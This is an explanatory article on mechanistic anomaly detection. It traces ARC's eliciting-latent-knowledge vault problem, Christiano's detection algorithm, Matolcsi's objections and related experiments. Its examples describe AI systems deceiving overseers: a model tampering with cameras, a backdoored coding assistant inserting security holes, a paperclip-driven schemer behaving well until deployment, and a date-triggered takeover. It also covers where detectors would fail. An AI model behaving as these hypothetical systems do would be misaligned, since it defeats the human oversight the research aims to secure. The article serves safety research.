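# Mechanistic anomaly detection from ARC's proposal to frontier-lab probes

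## The problem of a good result produced for the wrong reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed way to oversee an AI system when people cannot tell from its outputs alone whether something has gone wrong. The name builds on ordinary anomaly detection, in which a factory measures its widgets and throws out any that are several standard deviations from the average, without needing to know in advance what a bad widget looks like. Mark Xu, one of the researchers behind MAD, drew this comparison in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. In MAD, the overseer examines the system's reasoning rather than its outputs. The overseer first studies how the system produces its outputs on a trusted set of examples, where the overseer is confident that nothing has gone wrong. If the system later reaches a familiar-looking output through a different internal process, that output counts as an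 anomaly.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) in November 2022. ARC works mostly on theory, and other groups did much of the experimental work. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released datasets in August 2023 for a closely related problem, in which an AI manipulates the measurements people rely on. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a set of deliberately unreliable language models in December 2023 and reported tests of anomaly detectors on models of that kind in April 2025. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that a very simple detector could identify when a model with planted harmful behaviour was about to act on it.

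ARC also used to include a team called ARC Evals, which tested what new AI models could do. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and in December 2023 it became a separate nonprofit, METR. An "ARC evaluation" of a commercial model done before the split is usually the work of this team and has little to do with MAD.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC designed MAD for a problem it had described a year earlier in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and mechanical defences that protects a diamond. No human can operate the defences well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI does it. At the core of the AI is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and produces a video of what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions.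 People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted video rates best.

A person can follow a simple sequence of actions, but many sequences are far too complicated to follow, so the person can judge them only by the video. Suppose one sequence ends with the diamond on its pedestal, and another ends with the diamond gone and the camera altered to keep showing a diamond. The two videos can be identical, in which case the person rates them the same and nothing in the search favours the first sequence.

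In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the problem, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The AI in that version may be able to stop the thief, but it has no reason to, because its training rewarded pictures of a safe diamond and the photograph provides one.

Christiano and colleagues thought adding independent sensors, such as more cameras, was a sensible precaution, but they did not want to depend on it. A capable enough system might find a plan that defeats all the sensors together, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors is in an arms race with their own security system. Xu described to Filan an extreme case in which an AI has killed nearly everyone and hacked every camera and heartbeat monitor. One survivor, shut in a box with access to every sensor humans ever made, could not find out what had happened.

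Yet the predictor must treat the doctored camera differently from the working one somewhere in its calculations, because it could hardly predict what a doctored camera will show without accounting for the doctoring. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues say that the model "knows" about the tampering. They have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on clear cases, where some feature of the computation tracks a fact about the world and the model predicts better because of it. Getting a model to report such facts when humans cannot check the answer is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The project page for EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem.

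### Why correct labels can still train the wrong reporter

A natural approach is for engineers to add a second output to the predictor that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" ARC calls this output the reporter, and it uses the predictor's internal computation. Engineers could train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant. They would then hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions truthfully also answers the hard ones truthfully.

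Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce. For simplicity, they assumed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human has a cruder one for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". A *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's points and converts its location into the human's terms. A *human simulator* uses almost none of the predictor's variables. It works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

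| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Yes | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | Yes | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Diamond stolen, camera clumsily doctored | Yes | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Diamond stolen, camera doctored beyond human detection | No | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers on all the training data, so they have the same loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Nobody can tell from the labels which one training will find. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If a doctored video fools the human even once during labelling, only the human simulator reproduces the mistake, so it gets the lower loss.

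One way to try to get better labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the result, since the operator knows what really happened. This catches the simple human simulator. If the camera has a hundred software flaws that a human could think of, and the operator exploits number 9 while the observer checks only 12, 17 and 90, a reporter that copies the observer will get the case wrong. But a more thorough simulator, one that reasons as well as possible from everything humans know, would check all hundred and pass. It would still fail later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

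Another option is to penalise complexity, but once the predictor is complex enough, the penalty favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator. A direct translator needs something like a dictionary between two sets of concepts, which seems smaller than the whole model of human reasoning that a human simulator needs. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms, even "where is the diamond?" takes a lot of translating.

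Christiano and colleagues went through several more of these. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC asked outsiders for ideas and said it could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of so far. It did not conclude that the problem was hopeless, and the 2021 report puts Christiano's own odds that a solution exists at perhaps 50%. One idea left over from the report, examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, later became MAD.

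### The worst-case standard

ARC rejects a method as soon as someone can describe one plausible model that training might produce and on which the method fails. These counterexamples therefore don't need to show that a real network would become a human simulator, and none of them does. ARC's researchers treat this as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a case that defeats it. The builder then either shows that the case makes no sense or starts again.

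Most machine learning research uses a different standard. Researchers measure how often a model is right on a test set of labelled examples, and prefer the method with the better average. A method that works 99 times in 100 is good by that standard, but it fails in ARC's game if the breaker has a coherent account of the remaining failure.

For ELK, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. The breaker's story must also still make sense once the details are added. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a counterexample in which an AI simulates the world at the level of atoms. This failed on inspection because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. A less extreme version, in which the AI's concepts are merely lower-level than ours or alien to us, did make sense,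 so he went back to looking for a better method.

Part of the reason for such a harsh rule is that a test set can't cover the dangerous cases. Accuracy on labelled examples is evidence about situations that people can label correctly, and undetectable tampering is by definition a situation they would label wrongly. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writing for himself goes further and refuses to infer even a low average loss from a low loss on 100 random inputs. He argues that training has pushed the model hard towards looking good to people, and quite possibly towards fooling them, so its good behaviour on a sample deserves less trust than a sample from nature would. Christiano and colleagues also worried that a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart humans might stop working soon after AI can, with little warning and little time to invent another. Applying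 the rule is also quick, since two people with a whiteboard can reject an idea that would take months to implement.

The Alignment Research Center says on its website that the rule may miss methods that exploit important structure in realistic models. Many people who heard Christiano's failure stories objected that neural networks do not learn anything as tidy as inference in a Bayes net. He replied that capable models will probably do something similar in places, and that he doubts a method that fails on simple reasoning will succeed on messy reasoning. That seems a good reason to take the simple cases seriously, but it does not remove the objection, because a method could depend on some regularity that real networks share and invented ones lack, and the rule would reject it. Christiano himself put the chance of finding an alignment method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and guessed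 there was a 50% chance that theory would bring no big insights and only empirical work would matter.

Under ARC's standard, a single experiment in which a method fails on a real network can be enough to reject it, while a successful experiment shows only that the method works on the networks researchers happened to train.

### Activations, probes, backdoors and AUROC

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous ones. These numbers are the network's *activations*. They change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer reads from a running list of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. In a large model, the residual stream holds thousands of numbers for each word or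 piece of a word.

A *linear probe* is a very simple classifier that takes activations as its input. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

Here the $h$'s are the activations, the $w$'s are the probe's weights and $b$ is a constant. If the activations are 3 and 1, the weights are 2 and −1, and $b = 0$, the score is 5. Researchers usually find the weights by fitting them to labelled examples so that, for example, dishonest answers score high and honest ones low. The score depends only on how far the activations lie along one direction.

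A linear probe is about the smallest reporter one could attach to a model, and it has the same problem as larger reporters. If people supply the labels, a probe can fit them equally well by finding the direction for "the diamond is there" or the direction for "a person would think the diamond is there."

Experimenters therefore want cases where they know the truth because they arranged it. One way to create them is with a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security hole. The experimenter knows which inputs contain the phrase, so scoring a detector is easy.

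ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* separates two backdoor tasks. In *attack detection*, the defender has the model and a set of clean examples, and must recognise inputs that set off the backdoor as they arrive. In the other task, the defender has only the model and must work out whether it contains a backdoor, without seeing the trigger. ARC expected attack detection to be radically easier, and it is the version that matters for MAD. ARC also called backdoors much more artificial than the distinction it ultimately cares about, between a diamond that appears on camera because it is in the room and one that appears because someone tampered with the camera.

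Most of the experiments report their results as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose a detector scores two bad cases at 0.9 and 0.6, and three good cases at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a bad case and a good one, the bad case scores higher in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold or how many false alarms to expect.

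AUROC is also an average, which makes it a poor fit for ARC's standard. A detector that scores 999 out of 1,000 bad cases above every good case, and the last one below them all, has an AUROC of 0.999. ARC would still reject that detector if an AI could plausibly make its tampering look like the missed case.

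## ARC's proposal and the objections to it

In the Alignment Research Center post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano approaches the vault problem by asking why the model's predictions look the way they do. On a trusted set, where the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does, the predictions follow a specific pattern in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from several cameras agree, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. The vault's owners first need to find the reason for this pattern.

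### What counts as the normal reason

Christiano distinguishes two ways to explain why a model predicts that a diamond will stay where it is. The teleological explanation, which he sets aside, is that engineers trained the model to match reality, and real diamonds tend to stay where they are. The mechanistic explanation uses only the weights and the inputs. It should be possible to explain any behaviour this way, because after training the weights alone determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Only the mechanistic explanation can help with tampering, because a model that has learned to predict what cameras show will also predict what doctored cameras show, and its training explains both cases equally well.

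Suppose the model works by simulating light and atoms. The normal reason the diamond looks the same in every frame might then be that its atoms stay in a stable arrangement, which reflects light to the cameras in the same way each time. Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image still doesn't change, but this is because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and built the fake to match. The diamond's atoms did not stay in place, so the normal reason no longer holds.

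Christiano argues that it fails even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy. A diamond normally keeps its shape because small disturbances are too weak to rearrange it. The robbery was an enormous disturbance that someone had engineered to leave everything looking as before. He suggests that if a robber did keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could plausibly say that the robber had not stolen it.

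Nobody could prove that such a complicated simulation will produce stable diamonds. ARC therefore wants a *heuristic argument*, a reasoned estimate that can change in light of new considerations. Christiano admitted that he did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". He thought Redwood Research's causal scrubbing method might provide a different definition.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three challenges: defining explanations, finding them for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case happened because of a given explanation. ARC thinks finding explanations is the most likely to fail, because there is no simple, intuitive argument for why it should be feasible. The algorithm in the 2022 post addresses the third challenge and assumes the other two are already solved.

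### The formal problem

Christiano starts with a function $f$ that runs the model on an input and returns a number describing some property of the output. For the vault, $f$ could be the probability the model gives to the diamond appearing safe. There is a training set $D$, on which $f$ varies around its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and there is a new input $x^*$. The question is how much of the difference

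$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the normal reasons, meaning the ones that explain why $f$ varies on $D$. If $f$ averages 0.90 on $D$ and equals 1 on $x^*$, the overseer wants to know how much of the extra 0.10 comes from the things that usually push $f$ up, and how much from something new.

Ordinary anomaly detection checks whether $x^*$ itself looks odd, as it might if it came from a different source than $D$. Christiano asks whether $f$ handles $x^*$ abnormally. A model can handle an odd input normally. Xu gave Filan the example of a model that has learned to add and then receives two numbers larger than any it has seen. If the model adds them with the algorithm it learned in training, there is no mechanistic anomaly. A model can also handle an innocuous example from $D$ abnormally, and a detector that checked only the input would miss this.

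*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk by ARC's Eric Neyman, describes the plan in terms closer to standard machine learning. The overseer first searches for a heuristic argument that explains why the model performs well on $D$. The argument will involve certain features of the model's activations, which can be as simple as the product of three activations. The overseer then looks for outliers among those features and uses the features to predict how well the model will do on $x^*$. If the features account for the model's success on $x^*$, the explanation for $D$ also covers $x^*$.

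### The algorithm

A real model probably has many reasons for predicting that the diamond will look safe, perhaps a thousand separate rules of thumb. Some of them may be bad. Even if nobody tampered with a camera in $D$, tampering may have had a small probability, and a good explanation of the model would then include it. The overseer can't tell which reasons are bad, but an overseer who prepared $D$ carefully can reasonably believe that the bad reasons are rare in total.

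Christiano illustrates the idea with $N$ reasons that never overlap. They have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, which add up to the total probability that the diamond appears safe. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Find an explanation of the behaviour on $D$, including all $N$ reasons.
2. Choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the total probability of the bad reasons on $D$.
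3. Keep every set of reasons $S$ that covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the effect:
$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)(p_1 + \dots + p_N)$$
4. For a new input, work out how much of the effect each of these sets explains, and use the lowest figure as the input's score.

Christiano calls the sets that survive the third step "plausibly good", because any of them might be the complete list of good reasons. Taking the lowest figure is deliberately pessimistic. If even one of these sets leaves out what happened on $x^*$, the overseer can't rule out that it was bad, so the algorithm flags $x^*$.

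Suppose the diamond appears safe with probability 0.90, for three possible reasons, and the overseer chooses $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A plausibly good set must then cover a probability of at least $0.99 \times 0.90 = 0.891$. For two training sets, one with many attempted thefts and one with few, the table gives the probability of each reason and the probability that the other two cover.

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Many thefts: probability | Many thefts: covered without it | Few thefts: probability | Few thefts: covered without it |
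|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody disturbs it | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.89 | 0.010 |
| A guard stops a thief | 0.295 | 0.605 | 0.005 | 0.895 |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.005 | 0.895 | 0.005 | 0.895 |

When thefts are common, tampering is the only reason the overseer can leave out and still reach 0.891, so two sets of reasons remain, the full list and the list without tampering. If the diamond appears safe on a new input because someone tampered with the camera, the shorter list explains none of that appearance, so the score is 0 and the algorithm flags the input. If a guard stopped a thief, both lists fully explain the diamond's apparent safety, so the score is 1 and the input passes.

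When thefts are rare, the overseer can also leave out the guard, because the other two reasons still cover 0.895. A guard who stops a thief then gets a score of 0, just like tampering. Choosing a different $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because the method distinguishes the guard from tampering only by how common they are, and here they are equally common. If $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0056, the overseer can leave out neither, so both pass.

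Christiano discusses a mild and a severe version of this false alarm. In the mild version, the new input is ordinary, but the normal behaviour comes from a billion equally important factors and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, so any one factor is rare enough to leave out. The overseer can choose a smaller $\varepsilon$, or ask the AI for a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they normally do. In the severe version, $D$ contains no robberies. The AI may understand well how to stop a robber, but the first time it does so, the algorithm flags its defence just as it would flag tampering.

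The method also needs limits on which sub-explanations it may consider. Christiano wants choosing one to be like picking terms from a sum, as in the table, and not like training a classifier that can accept or reject individual cases. Such a classifier could cover nearly all of $D$ and still leave out whichever input the overseer was checking, so the lowest score would always be 0.

### A second sensor to stop the false alarms

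The guard and the tamperer are both unusual links in the chain of events that ends with a diamond on camera. A single sensor isn't enough to pick out the link the owner cares about, which is the diamond being safe. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor to identify it, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody tries to steal the diamond, or when a guard stops a thief, the diamond's safety is the common cause of good readings from both sensors. When a thief tampers with both sensors, the readings still agree, but their common cause is the thief.

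The overseer now asks for an explanation of why both sensors so often give good readings together. As before, a sub-explanation must cover $1-\varepsilon$ of this pattern on the trusted set, and the overseer looks for the one that explains the least on the new input. The sub-explanation must now also explain each sensor's reading on the new input separately.

Any sub-explanation of the trusted set has to include the fact that a safe diamond makes the two sensors agree, since this accounts for nearly all the agreement there. To explain the camera reading on the guard's input, it also has to include the fact that the guard's action made the diamond safe. Together, these facts explain why the sensors agree on that input, so the algorithm doesn't flag it. For the thief's input, the overseer can include the fact that tampering produces a good camera reading and the fact that it produces a good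 plate reading, but leave out the fact that tampering makes the two agree. This explains each reading but not their agreement, so the algorithm flags the input.

In theory, the method works even though the thief in the example has fooled both sensors, whereas adding more sensors helps only if the thief misses one. Christiano said that whether it works in practice depends on details of explanations that nobody had settled, and that ARC had mostly set it aside. That seems not to have changed. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that ARC had not spent much time recently on training models using the causes of what people observe, because finding explanations at all was probably the main bottleneck.

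In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, a reader called Vaniver objected that unusual reasons are the typical case. If an AI invents the first cure for a cancer, there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano answered that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason, which is that a healthy patient is in front of the camera, but can *be healthy* for an unusual reason. The second sensor is meant to distinguish the two. He was more confident that ARC had chosen the right problem than that this strategy would solve it.

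### Why a deceptive model should look anomalous

ARC hoped that MAD would also catch *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. Christiano imagines a network trained to predict videos whose real goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. During training, it predicts accurately because it works out that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it concludes that some deliberately wrong answers would help a robot rebellion that would lead to more paperclips.

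Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, so a detector can't rely on an unfamiliar part becoming active. In training, the model's decision to answer honestly stays fixed and its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, whereas in the rebellion its answers vary because of strategy.

Filan put a simpler case to Xu, in which an AI checks the date each day, behaves well before day 50 and tries to take over on day 50, but its training ends on day 40. Xu replied that an explanation of why this AI never harmed anyone in training would have to include the fact that the date check always came out the same way. On day 50 the check comes out differently, so the explanation no longer holds, and the overseer can raise an alarm without knowing what the AI is about to do.

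Vikrant Varma raised a harder case in a comment on the Alignment Research Center post. He argued that if deceptive reasoning already shapes the model's good behaviour in training, it will be part of the explanation of normal behaviour. Christiano replied that this was fine as long as the reasoning always reached the same conclusion in training, "tell the truth". The overseer can then replace the reasoning with that constant and still explain nearly everything on the training set. When the reasoning later leads the model to lie, that explanation fails and the algorithm flags the output.

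Xu points out that the same logic produces false alarms. For a model trained entirely on data from before 2024, the first message it receives in 2024 changes something that was constant throughout training. He splits MAD into two problems. In the first, new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and the AI misbehaves perhaps once in a billion cases. With a million clean samples, the overseer can flag everything new with a false alarm rate of about one in a million, and collecting more data lowers the rate further. In the second, the world changes after training. Collecting more samples from before the change doesn't help, and most objections to MAD concern this problem.

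A correct alarm is useful only if people can act on it. Christiano proposed shutting the model down and retraining it on the input that set off the alarm. He noted that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or if people still can't tell what the right answer was after the alarm draws their attention to the input.

### Can an overseer always tell two reasons apart?

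The whole scheme assumes that when a model has two different reasons for the same output, a practical method exists for telling which one applied. Christiano didn't know of any clear case where this fails, and under ARC's worst-case standard one case would matter a great deal. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the closest thing he had found, a test for prime numbers. To test a number $n$, pick a smaller number $a$ at random and check whether

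$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n,$$

that is, whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

A Carmichael number passes a test for primes without being prime, much as a stolen diamond might still show up on camera. Mathematicians can quickly tell Carmichael numbers from primes with a small change to the same test. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano asked whether this was a lucky fact about numbers or an example of something that had to be true, but he had no general argument that it had to be.

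Ramana Kumar, another commenter, worried about a model whose concept of "the same object" resembles ours on the training data but isn't quite ours. The model might then predict a diamond on camera for its normal reason when the real diamond was gone. Christiano said this did not look possible to him, and asked for a concrete story of what the robber had done and how the model represented it. He also pointed out that the algorithm needs only one explanation that covers the training set but not the new input.

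Kumar then argued that the approach could not be falsified, because a counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, and the proposal nearly defines "knows" in a way that rules this out. Christiano disagreed, saying that people can look for cases where a model intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms but no heuristic argument separates them. He also said that once ARC has a working method, people can test it on backdoors and tampered sensors. This answers the charge in principle, but both tests need a clear definition of a heuristic argument. Without one, a defender can always say that the right argument exists but hasn't been found. Christiano granted that the last step of the plan was hard to judge before the first was finished.

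Charlie Steiner asked whether the overseer would need a second AI to inspect the first, and then a third to inspect the second. Christiano said it would not. The overseer searches for an explanation that covers the training set and for a part of that explanation that fails on the new input. A computer can quickly check any proposed answer to either search, so the overseer doesn't have to trust whatever does the searching.

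### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025. He left because he no longer thought the plan would work, and published three posts explaining why. ARC recommends them to readers who want to understand the objections to its research. The second post, Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), discusses the false alarms that Christiano described in 2022.

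Suppose a robber builds a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI shoots them down with its own nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Nothing like this happened in training. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would include this among the normal reasons for the diamond to appear on camera but exclude tampering. His colleagues agreed that a method based only on examples would flag the nanobots, but they expected false alarms only in such outlandish cases. He expected them whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. He says it is hard to disagree properly about this because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms could be counted.

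By the time Matolcsi was at ARC, its proposed answer relied on tampering being *fragile*, an idea he thinks grew out of the two-sensor repair. Suppose the overseer deletes half of the AI's planned actions and uses the model to predict what the cameras would show. If the AI was honestly defending the diamond, the half-finished defence might fail, and every camera would show an empty pedestal. If the AI was tampering, the remaining actions might doctor only one of two cameras, and their images would conflict. The overseer therefore looks for any subset of the actions for which the predicted camera images are inconsistent.

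Matolcsi calls this clever, and he supports experiments that disrupt a model's activations to see whether signs of deception come out. But he has four doubts about it as a solution:

- Nobody has said how to carry it out, or why heuristic arguments would be a good tool for the job.
- The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of actions. This worries him least, because an efficient search could probably get around it.
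- The AI could hire people to do the tampering, or build another AI to do it. Half of a hiring plan probably leads to no tampering at all, and so to a coherent picture.
- If a *robber* is trying to doctor the cameras, an honest AI has to defend them. Half of that defence leaves some cameras in the robber's hands, and the picture becomes incoherent although the AI did nothing wrong.

ARC hoped to handle hired tamperers by deleting parts of the *explanation* instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include one step for each camera the hired people tamper with, and removing one of these steps would make the cameras disagree. Matolcsi never understood how this would work for a step such as "gravity is constant", which an honest defence also relies on, though he says he may have misunderstood the proposal. He reports that ARC accepted the weakness in the case of the robber who attacks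 the cameras, and had no solution.

ARC often avoided the question of what counts as an anomaly by studying a simpler problem, *safe distillation*. In this problem, a fast model U has learned to give the same answers as a slow, trusted model T, but U might be scheming. An anomaly is any case where U does something T would not. The detector has to catch these cases in about the time U takes to run, so it can't run T and compare.

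The definition is now clear, but Matolcsi could not see how to use T. The vague plan was to match parts of U's computation with parts of T's. But T could be a chess program that searches every possible line of play, and U a network that picks strong moves almost at once. They would often choose the same move, yet he could not imagine finding anything in U's activations that corresponds to a step in T's search. If the two models can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about both. He concluded that safe distillation leaves the overseer with the original problem of learning from examples what is normal.

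His last objection concerns deceptive alignment. A schemer that betrays its owners is arguably acting for the same reason as it did in training, when it behaved well because that would gain it the most power in the long run. It may also have done small harmful things in training that nobody noticed, in which case the betrayal isn't entirely new. Filan had put a similar point to Xu in 2023. If a person learning chess counts as using familiar reasoning, because all problem-solving is alike at some very general level, then waiting for a chance to take over and then taking it could count as familiar too. Xu called the objection "extremely valid".

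Christiano's reply partly answers Varma. The algorithm doesn't have to describe the schemer at such a general level. If the schemer decided to tell the truth on every training example, some sub-explanation treats that decision as a constant, and that sub-explanation fails when the schemer lies. This works only if the training data is clean, which is why the small harmful acts are a problem. The more detailed description also makes false alarms worse, because a method that flags every change in something that was constant during training will also flag the first message from a new year. Matolcsi saw no reason to expect that any level of detail would catch the schemer without also flagging a lot of harmless novelty, and ARC has not shown that one exists.

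### ARC's replies

Some of ARC's replies are in the comments under the first of the three posts, Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One staff member wrote that false alarms in MAD were among the objections they found most serious. They thought ARC should focus for now on the smaller goal of developing a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply to neural networks. In their view, MAD mainly serves to show what such a theory could be used for, and ARC could revise the MAD proposal later.

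Another exchange was about how much an explanation may take for granted. A language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama" because the two words often appeared together in its training data, and there is little more to explain. Matolcsi feared that an explanation might take "the model behaves well when asked to" for granted in the same way, and so leave out the scheming behind it. One commenter hoped that the search for explanations could copy training closely enough to take for granted only what the model had learned as a bare fact. Deception involves reasoning inside the model, so it would not count as such a fact. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training does not reliably remove scheming and he saw no reason why a search that imitates training would reliably expose it.

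The writer of a 2026 reply, apparently Christiano since he had just returned to ARC, takes a firmer position. ARC now wants to explain *everything* that happens inside a purely computational system, and to take for granted only facts about data from outside. A method that prefers simple facts could take for granted that "Obama follows Barack" in the data, but not that "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. The writer also accepts part of the worry about AIs that hand over their work, agreeing that if an AI builds another AI, ARC's methods do not guarantee that the second one will be aligned.

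This reply answers the schemer objection better than the nanobot objection. If ARC can explain all of a model's internal machinery, the explanation should include any decision to behave well for now. But even a complete account of how the AI defends the diamond doesn't settle which new defences are acceptable, and the reply contains no new proposal for deciding this. An ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that much of what is now central to the agenda does not appear in Matolcsi's posts, so some of his criticism applies to an earlier plan.

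### Three problems for experimenters

Christiano also proposed three kinds of experiment that other groups could start without waiting for ARC's theory. He thought they were better targets than ELK because existing models already pose hard anomaly detection problems but not yet hard cases of ELK.

The first is attack detection, in a version where the backdoor makes the model output large numbers. This version has two clearly different mechanisms and works even in very small models. To make the task hard, the defender must commit to a method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. When a reader asked why a defender couldn't just memorise the bad inputs, Xu replied in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post that the attacker picks them after the defender specifies the defence. Christiano said that if defenders could reliably win this game, it would be meaningful evidence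 that people can tell mechanisms apart inside a model.

The second approach is to find cases where an ordinary model already does the same thing for different reasons. A language model writing a story might have a character answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the information, or because the character wouldn't know the answer. It might have a character scream from fear or from excitement. The researcher collects many cases that come from one reason and tests whether a detector flags cases that come from the other. Nobody has planted anything in the model, so these cases are closer to the distinction ARC cares about, but the researcher has to find out which reason was at work.

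The third is a set of toy versions of ELK. In one, a robot moves around a grid with a diamond, some rocks, two cameras that detect colour and a plate that measures weight. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model learns to predict the sensor readings, and the detector must separate cases where the diamond stayed in place from cases where a rock of the right colour blocks the cameras and one of the right weight sits on the plate. Christiano expected that training a classifier on labelled examples would solve these toy problems, because nothing in them makes a human simulator easier to learn than a direct translator. Solving them by MAD, without labelled examples of the trick, would be harder, but he thought such a solution would be fairly likely to carry over to more difficult cases.

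### What a full solution would have to do

The proposal implies six requirements. An experiment can meet only some of them, so a good result does not by itself show that a detector solves ARC's problem.

1. *The overseer needs no description of the bad behaviour in advance.* A detector that looks for signs of lying, or for a known kind of sabotage, has had help that ARC's overseer would not have.
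2. *The detector learns only from trusted data.* If the researchers fit it to labelled examples of tampering, or use such examples to choose between several detectors, they have relaxed this requirement.
3. *It judges the mechanism.* It has to separate two cases with the same output, and it should not do so merely because one of the inputs looks strange.
4. *It tolerates benign novelty.* A new way of protecting the diamond should pass. To test this, an experiment needs harmless examples that differ from the trusted set as much as the harmful ones do.
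5. *It works the first time.* A single theft or takeover may be impossible to undo, so the alarm has to come on the first bad case and before the AI's action takes effect.
6. *It works in the worst case.* It must succeed even on a model whose concepts are nothing like ours.

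## What has been proved, and where ARC's theory stands

The algorithm that ARC sketched in 2022 needs a heuristic argument that explains the model's normal behaviour. Running the model many times can't replace that argument, because it shows how often something happens without explaining why it happens.

### A heuristic argument about a small circuit

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, build heuristic arguments from the default assumption that two events are independent. They estimate the probability that both events occur by multiplying the events' probabilities, and revise that estimate if someone finds a connection between them.

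Their example is a small logic circuit with three input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The question is how often the circuit outputs 1. The following circuit gives the same estimate and the same true answer as theirs:

- Gate X outputs 1 if exactly one of $z_1$ and $z_3$ is 1.
- Gate A outputs 1 if X is 1 and at least one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is 1.
- Gate B outputs 1 if X is 1 and at least one of $z_2$ and $z_3$ is 1.
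- The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1.

X is 1 half the time, and at least one of two random bits is 1 three quarters of the time. Treating these as independent gives A a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and B the same. Treating A and B as independent as well, the chance that exactly one of them is 1 is

$$\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{3}{8} = \tfrac{30}{64} \approx 0.47.$$

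The true answer is 2/8, because only the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce a 1. The estimate is too high because A and B both depend on X, so they tend to be 1 together. Both are 1 on 2 of the 8 inputs, whereas assuming independence gives 9/64, or about 1 in 7. Once someone points out the shared gate and works out its effect, the estimate becomes the correct 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8.

Trying all eight inputs also gives 2/8, but it does not reveal that the shared gate lowers the number. An anomaly detector needs this information because it has to check whether the reason that held on the trusted set still holds on a new input.

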